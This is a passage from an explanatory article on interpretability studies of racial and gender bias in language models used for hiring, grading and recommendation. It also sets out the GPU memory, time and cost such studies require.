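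The edit also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. On the plain prompt, they changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. With Meta's details, the rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% in Gemma-3 12B and fell from 39.7% to 32.9% in Mistral. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but the rates for each group don't fit this explanation well. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. In Mistral, the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%, while the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%.

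If the edit only moved everyone to a neutral point between the groups, both rates should have ended up between the original two. One possible reason they didn't is that the midpoint comes from short synthetic scenarios and may not be neutral for a long résumé. The race direction may also overlap with something else the model uses to judge candidates, such as expertise. An employer would need to readjust the model's standards after the edit, even if the racial gap had disappeared.

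### A race subspace that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B short invented applications for university places and jobs, each with a name that signalled one of four racial groups. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants. Its bias score for hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

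Instead of a single direction, they looked for a subspace, which is a set of directions. Their method, distributed alignment search, takes two applications, t and s, and replaces the part of t's activation inside the subspace with the corresponding part of s's:

H′ = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

P keeps the part inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace until the model gives the verdict it would have given if s's name had been on t's application. The edit produced that verdict in up to 85% of test cases when applied at the last token of the prompt. The chosen subspace had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it was not a compact representation of race.

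To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They scored bias by taking the standard deviation of the four verdicts on each application (1 for "Yes", 0 for "No"), averaging over applications and multiplying by 100. Zero means the name never changes the verdict, and 50 is the maximum. Gemma's score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. Deleting the subspace cut the admissions score to 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Rejecting everyone also scores zero, so they also report acceptance rates.

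Deleting the subspace found for admissions cut the bias score in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7, but deleting a random subspace of the same size cut it to 4.0, so much of the reduction may have nothing to do with race. When the application was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit reduced the average acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit lowered bias substantially, but so did averaging the model's entire activation at that layer.

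Karvonen and Marks edited far fewer directions, but at every layer and token, and in models about four to fourteen times as large. Any of these differences could explain why their edit transferred better. To find out, researchers would have to vary them one at a time on the same prompts.

### Biased scores from models used as judges

Companies also use language models to grade the answers of other models. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges on answers with irrelevant cues attached, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. On a 1-to-10 scale, negative cues lowered the average score in all seven models, by 0.36 points in GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 in Qwen3-14B. Positive cues had much smaller effects.

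The researchers examined the activations of only three of the seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. For each type of cue, they estimated a direction from the change in activations that the cue produced. Adding this direction while the model read an answer without the cue lowered the score, as the cue had done. Subtracting it while the model read an answer with the cue returned the score to near normal. A random direction of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect.

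They also swapped in the direction for a different cue. Its effect was less than half that of the correct direction but at least 2.8 times that of a random one, so the biases seem to overlap partly. In Llama, each type of bias took up about three to five dimensions at layer 25, which suggests that editing a single direction wouldn't remove all of it.

A simple classifier based on these directions could also predict which answers Llama would mark down, even on three benchmarks it wasn't trained on. Given one answer that Llama marked down and one that it didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text.

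Xu and colleagues use steering to test for causes but don't propose it as a remedy. Subtracting a direction restores a fair score only if researchers know that the cue is present and how far it has moved the activation. An affine edit adjusts the shift for each input, so it would be easier to use on ordinary answers, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

### What can survive the edit

Removing a direction completely can still leave information about the group in the activations. In the two-number example, the edit moves the group averages to (2.4, 0.7) and (1.6, 1.3). The averages now have the same projection on the race direction, but they still differ, so a new probe could tell the groups apart. They differ because scaling turned the direction away from the line between the two averages. A method called LEACE avoids the problem by making the averages identical.

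Activations can still carry information about group membership after the groups' averages are made identical. Suppose that, along some direction, one group's activations are split equally between −1 and +1, while the other group's are always 0. Both groups average zero, so no linear probe can separate them, but an MLP layer could respond to the distance from zero. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that sensitive attributes can remain in this nonlinear form after debiasing.

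Their own experiments show why an edit shouldn't be judged by the activations alone. They asked models to recommend books, films or games, changing only a statement about the user, such as "The user is a woman". Steering reduced the difference this made to the activations by a factor of up to eight, but the recommendations for the two users became less alike in every condition they tested.

Information about race can also remain in a model whose decisions look fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with White names and 27.1% with Black names. But when the researchers added a large multiple of the average difference between the groups' activations at certain middle layers, the model reversed nearly all of the approvals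 they tested for applicants with White names. The same kind of edit had much less effect on applicants with Black names. In Qwen2.5-14B, it had the most effect on applicants with Black names.

The edit that reversed nearly all the approvals was 40 times the average difference between the groups. This shows that a very large edit can change the model's decisions, but not that race influences its ordinary decisions.

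### Newer models and other decisions

No one seems to have directly replicated Karvonen and Marks's edit or tested it on models released in 2026. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so an employer can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface. Karvonen and Marks covered only IT jobs, without detailed job descriptions, and only two races and two genders. More groups would require more directions, because the averages of four groups, for example, can differ in three independent ways.

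In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether newer models show the same preferences by running 24,024 pairs of job applications through each of 14 models released up to April 2026. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Each of the 13 later models either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest, had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a reversal between generations of models, possibly due to changes in post-training. But GPT-3.5 is their only model from before 2024, so older models might have varied more than this one result suggests.

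The direction of a bias can also depend on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from descriptions the researchers added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In three of the four models they tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate when the descriptions were the same for both. A model could therefore interview more women and still suggest paying them less. Researchers would need to test an edit on both decisions, because removing the gap in interviews might leave the gap in pay.

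### What a successful edit proves

If removing a race direction closes a hiring gap, the gap probably depended on something that varies along that direction. It may not be race alone, because a direction built from group averages can also capture other traits associated with the names, such as class. The college results make race a more likely explanation but don't prove it.

The edit might also reduce bias by disrupting the model generally. Nguyen and Tan's result with a random subspace makes this a serious possibility, and Karvonen and Marks don't report a test with random directions. General damage is unlikely in Mistral and Gemma-2, whose MMLU scores fell only slightly, but it is harder to rule out in Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.71 points and accepted many more candidates.

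An edit at every layer and token can't show where the model inferred race or how that inference affected the verdict. Researchers could instead edit one layer at a time, first only at the name and then only at "Answer:", and see which edits close the gap. They would also need to check that the direction affects the decision itself, since two representations of the same concept can affect different outputs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example involving two features for "green". Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass. Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged but changed the answer when the prompt asked for green's numerical colour code.

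The edit also doesn't show why the preference exists. It could come from pre-training text, from post-training meant to prevent discrimination, or from both. Applying the same edit to a base model and its post-trained version would show whether both have a preference along that direction, but not which training examples produced it.

Karvonen and Marks's edit also does not explain why Meta's details made the gap larger. The details might make the model represent race more strongly, or make its verdict more sensitive to an existing representation of race. Researchers could measure how far apart the Williams and Baker activations are along the race direction, with and without the details. If the distance stays the same while the gap in logit difference grows, the change must come from how later parts of the model use the information. If neither changes, the details probably made the model more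 selective, so that a bias it already had began to change verdicts.

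## How much computing these studies need

Some of these methods take minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), while others are practical only for a large company. Researchers usually report computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Most of the figures below are for Nvidia's A100, which has 40 or 80 GB of memory, or its newer H200, which has 141 GB.

### Weights, passes and stored activations

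A GPU needs enough memory for the model's weights before it can run anything. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model needs

8 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes = 16 GB

which fits on any A100. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB. Pepper and colleagues, who trained small adapters that help a model describe its own activations, used one 80 GB A100 for models of 7 to 14 billion weights and three for models of 70 to 72 billion.

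Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their weights for each token but still need all of them in memory. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights per token, but storing them all at 16 bits each takes 70 GB. Researchers can save memory by storing weights at 8 or 4 bits, but the rounding slightly changes the activations they want to study.

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. An A100 GPU can do about 312 trillion operations a second in theory. At 40% of that speed, it can run forward passes of an 8-billion-parameter model over 24 million tokens in about 50 minutes. A backward pass also needs more memory, because the GPU has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass.

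These estimates count only arithmetic, and real runs can take much longer. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma-2 2B and its transcoders over 24 million tokens, which took about 5 hours on a 40 GB A100. By the same rule, the model's own arithmetic should take less than 20 minutes. The rest of the time was presumably spent running the transcoders and processing and storing data. Shabalin and Piotrowski designed a transcoder in which one step could in principle run up to 160 times as fast as usual, but it ran only about twice as fast because the GPU spent its time fetching numbers from memory.

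Saving activations can take more space than the model itself. If each activation has 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, one layer's activations for 24 million tokens take

24 × 10⁶ × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 197 GB

and all 32 layers would take about 6.3 TB. Golimblevskaia and colleagues stored only the active transcoder features, which took about 12 GB per layer. Storing the full activations of Gemma-2 2B would have taken about 111 GB per layer. The saving has a price, since anything the transcoder failed to capture is missing from the stored data.

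Training a probe takes far less storage if researchers save only the last token's activations. For 20,000 hiring prompts that end in "Answer:", those activations take up about 5 GB across all 32 layers, and a laptop could train the probes.

### Training and labelling a dictionary

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders can be large networks themselves. Gemma 3 4B has activations of 2,560 numbers. A transcoder with 262,144 features for one of its layers has an input direction and an output direction for each feature, about 1.3 billion weights in total. Adam, a common training method, keeps four numbers for every weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages). At four bytes each, these numbers take up about 21 GB of memory, on top of the 8 GB for the language model.

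A full set of these transcoders, one for each of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, would have about 46 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model itself.

Cross-layer transcoders grow faster still, because each feature has a separate output direction for every layer it can write to. One public example for Llama 3.2 1B has about 32,000 features in each of 16 layers. The number of output directions per feature falls from 16 in the first layer to one in the last, for an average of 8.5. Because each activation has 2,048 numbers, the whole dictionary has about 10 billion weights, roughly eight times as many as the model.

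Researchers also have to work out what the features mean, usually by having another language model label them from examples. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose labelled 400 features at a time, and the labelling model processed 40 passages of 256 tokens, or about 10,000 tokens, for each feature. Labelling all 262,144 features of one transcoder this way would require processing 2.7 billion tokens. That would take roughly 95 A100-hours with an 8-billion-parameter labelling model, far longer than training the transcoder. Checking the labels would take more computing time.

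Labelling can be cheap when each item is short. Pepper and colleagues paid about $300 for Claude to write roughly 840,000 descriptions of Wikipedia topics. Shabalin and Piotrowski made 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude to test how interpretable their features and neurons were.

Evaluation can also take more computing time than training. Pepper and colleagues used an estimated 50 to 80 GPU-hours to train adapters and about 136 to test them. Generating and scoring text for one 70-billion-parameter model took 59 of the testing hours.

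### Reported budgets

The table gives budgets from six studies. Some rows cover one step and others a whole project.

| Study | Work | Models | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prama and colleagues | Us-versus-them bias circuits, whole study | GPT-2 Small to Llama-3 8B | One machine with two A100s |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Running 24 million tokens and storing active features | Gemma-2 2B | About 5 A100-hours |
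| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Analysing 1,000 features | Gemma-2 2B | About 8 A100-hours, or up to 20 with effects on the output |
| Pepper and colleagues | Training one adapter | 7B to 14B | 4–6 A100-hours |
| Pepper and colleagues | Training one adapter | 70B to 72B | 27–45 A100-hours |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | One transcoder for one layer | Gemma 3 4B | About 3 H200-hours |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Five transcoders for all layers | Gemma 3 4B | About 140 H200-hours |
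| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Whole study | 1B to 35B | 1,000–1,200 H200-hours |
| Quirke and colleagues | Sparse dictionaries, whole study | SmolLM2 135M and 1.7B | About 500 A100-hours, plus 100 for preliminary runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Mechanistic data attribution, whole study | Mainly Pythia, 14M to 160M | About 800 A100-hours |

The hours aren't directly comparable, because an H200 is roughly two to three times as fast as an A100, depending on whether arithmetic or memory speed limits the work. The 140 H200-hours for the five all-layer transcoders might equal 330 to 440 A100-hours. Quirke and colleagues used A40, A100 and H100 processors and converted the total to A100-hours.

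The size of the studied model doesn't reliably predict how much computing a study needs. Quirke and colleagues studied much smaller models than Pepper and colleagues but used more computing, partly because they trained most of their dictionaries on 10 billion tokens and repeated many runs with three random seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their main transcoders on about 490 million tokens each.

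Published totals often leave out failed and exploratory runs. Quirke and colleagues estimate these runs separately, at a fifth of their main budget. Shabalin and Piotrowski exclude exploratory runs that produced no reported numbers, though they say most of their individual estimates are too high. The items they list add up to about 900 to 1,020 hours, slightly less than their stated total. Anyone planning a first study should probably allow for at least twice the published figure, since they will make mistakes that the original researchers had already made.

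### The largest efforts

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. Shabalin and Piotrowski used its transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer for models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. For the 27B model, a transcoder of that width for one layer has 2.8 billion weights, so a set covering all 62 layers would have about 175 billion, as many as GPT-3. The collection also includes versions with different numbers of active features, so its total is larger.

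Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but hasn't published the model's dimensions. If the model had 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, like Llama 3.1 8B, and the features were spread evenly over the layers, the transcoder's output directions alone would have about 2 trillion weights. Storing them at 16 bits would take 4 TB, the memory of 29 H200 GPUs, and training would take more.

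Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, need less memory than that but have to generate more text. For activations taken two thirds of the way through an 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder's two networks have about 13 billion weights in total. Training all of them with Adam would take about 213 GB of memory, so even this small version needs several GPUs.

The reinforcement learning stage also requires a new description every time. Pepper and colleagues measured 1,521 generated tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100. At that speed, a million descriptions of 100 tokens each take about 18 GPU-hours. A 70-billion-parameter model would take about 160 GPU-hours if speed falls in proportion to size. These estimates exclude the computing needed to train the two models on the results.

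Even a very large open model can have a small dictionary. The company Goodfire released a sparse autoencoder for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, and Pepper and colleagues used about 61,500 of its features. A dictionary of that size has about a billion weights, fewer than the one-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 4B. Most of the computing goes into running the large model to produce activations. Running Llama's first 50 layers over 490 million tokens would take about 95 A100-hours. Covering all 80 layers would take more computing to run the model and would require a separate dictionary for each layer.

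The largest open models have around a trillion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take 2 TB of memory, which requires 15 H200 GPUs. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, and Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on such models. The models already have so many neurons that a transcoder would need an impractically large number of features to improve on the neurons. Researchers can instead study the neurons directly, without a second network.

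### Making a study cheaper

Using a dictionary that someone else has trained usually reduces computing the most. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used public transcoders and have released their analyses of every feature's weights, so a researcher with a suspicious feature in Gemma-2 2B can look it up before running anything. But public dictionaries exist only for certain models. Most are trained on a base model and general text, so they may describe a fine-tuned hiring model poorly or lack a feature for the bias being studied.

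Gradient approximations save even more computing time when researchers are searching for the components that affect a decision. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, patching each head separately at every position in 200 pairs of 500-token prompts would take about 1,800 A100-hours. Estimating all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair would take about a minute of arithmetic. Researchers can then patch the highest-ranked heads in an hour or two to check the estimates.

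Grouping similar features before testing them works on the same principle. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Gemma-2 2B chooses a later word in advance. Testing each of 16,000 features in 26 layers at 100 token positions would require about 42 million tests for one prompt, or 48 days at a tenth of a second per test. (The paper gives 4.2 million tests, but its own figures multiply to ten times that.)

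The researchers first found a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 active features that accounted for at least 60% of the model's prediction. They kept only the features that promoted a later word, and grouped those that promoted the same word at the same place. The groups had about 50 members on average, so there were at most about 600 groups. Testing each group once would take about a minute, but the researchers also had to find the circuit and tried several strengths. This kind of shortcut skips features outside the circuit, so it could miss a weak contribution to bias.

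Researchers can also study fewer layers, tokens or features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' software can store only selected layers. They also compared descriptions based on 24 million tokens with descriptions based on 2.3 billion. The larger dataset gave the best results, but the smaller one was competitive and, at their measured speed, would take about 5 GPU-hours to run instead of 480. Analysing all 426,000 features in the model's transcoders would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, so they sampled about 250 features per layer for some tests.

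To describe some features without running a large dataset through the model, the researchers looked for tokens whose vectors strongly matched the feature's input direction, or that activated earlier features connected to it. They then ran each token through the model to check. This produced a description for 59% of features in GPT-2 but only 33% in Gemma and 25% in Llama. The method would miss features that depend on context, such as one that responds to an employment gap only on a woman's résumé.

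Better training methods also reduce the computing needed. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized transcoder features with the directions of existing neurons, training reached the same error sooner. Pepper and colleagues found that one adapter trained on all 32 layers of a Llama model worked slightly better than 32 separate ones.

Software libraries mainly save researchers' time, but they can also make better use of hardware. Prama and colleagues used TransformerLens, which gives access to a model's internal values without custom code for each model. CLT-Forge, an open library for cross-layer transcoders, can split training across several GPUs and compress stored activations, so a small group doesn't have to write that code itself.

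Researchers without enough memory for a large model can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs large open models on its own machines for academic researchers in the US and elsewhere. They write an experiment with a library called nnsight, send it to the service and get back the values they asked for. The service works well for a patching experiment that returns two logits per prompt, but is less well suited to training a dictionary, which needs billions of numbers from the model.

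### A bias study on three budgets

The plans below use the hiring example, with résumé prompts of 500 tokens. The times assume that an A100 reaches 40% of its theoretical speed, so real runs will probably take longer.

One 80 GB A100 GPU, used for a day, is enough to study a model with about 8 billion weights. Running 10,000 prompt pairs takes about 20 minutes, which leaves time to repeat the test with several instructions and with names swapped within the same group. Researchers can train probes on the saved activations, rank attention heads with gradients, and patch every head at "Answer:" on 200 pairs, which takes about four hours. They can then try an affine edit and run the prompts again.

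This is enough to find out whether the model treats the names differently, whether its activations distinguish the groups, which heads affect the verdict on these prompts, and whether an edit closes the gap. It leaves little time to correct mistakes, and finding out how much the answers depend on the choice of model would take more computing.

A small cluster of eight A100s provides 1,344 GPU-hours in a week. With that much computing, researchers can repeat the circuit search with new templates, new prompt samples and random edges as a control. They can also compare several model families, test each base model against its post-trained version, and include a 70-billion-parameter model. If an 8-billion-parameter model has public checkpoints, running the 10,000 pairs on 100 of them takes about 36 hours.

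They could also train one-layer transcoders, at perhaps 7 to 10 A100-hours each, and analyse a few thousand features. Tracing an attention head to its training examples is possible but would use much of the available computing time. Chen and colleagues report 80 A100-hours for this on OLMo-2 1B and 384 on OLMo-2 7B. They could therefore use the cluster to find out whether a finding is stable, when the bias appeared and which training texts may have contributed.

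The cluster can do little to confirm that those texts caused the bias, because that requires retraining. Chen and colleagues limited their retraining tests to models of up to 160 million weights because of the computing required. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,330 A100-hours, which would occupy the cluster for the entire week.

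A laboratory with tens of thousands of GPU-hours can change the training data and see whether the bias changes. To compare ordinary and filtered pre-training text, it could train 1-billion-parameter models on each, with three random seeds per version. This would take about 8,000 A100-hours, plus the time to post-train copies of each model. The laboratory could also build a cross-layer transcoder or a natural language autoencoder for a model that employers use.

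Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 370,000 A100 GPU-hours for each random seed, so even a laboratory would struggle to repeat a study with several seeds at this scale.

If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the GPU time costs about $50 for the day, $2,700 for the week and $16,000 for the six small training runs. Prices vary, but for the two smaller studies the researchers' salaries will almost certainly cost more than the computing.

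### When more computing doesn't help

Probes, patching and activation edits all require the model's weights, or a service that runs these experiments on the user's behalf, and a larger budget can't make up for lacking both. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models. An outside researcher can still send those models résumés with swapped names, and some interfaces return probabilities for the most likely tokens, which gives a finer measure than "Yes" or "No". But the researcher can't patch an attention head in these models, even through the National Deep Inference Fabric, which hosts only open models.

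Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 but not its training text, so nobody outside the company can trace a Llama attention head to the training examples behind it, whatever their budget. This kind of tracing requires models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo.

Anyone may download a trillion-parameter open model, but few have enough computing power to run it. Shared services and grants of computing time can help. For a closed model, the company would have to run the experiments itself or let outside researchers run them on its systems. Otherwise, researchers have to study an open model, which may reach the same answers in a different way.
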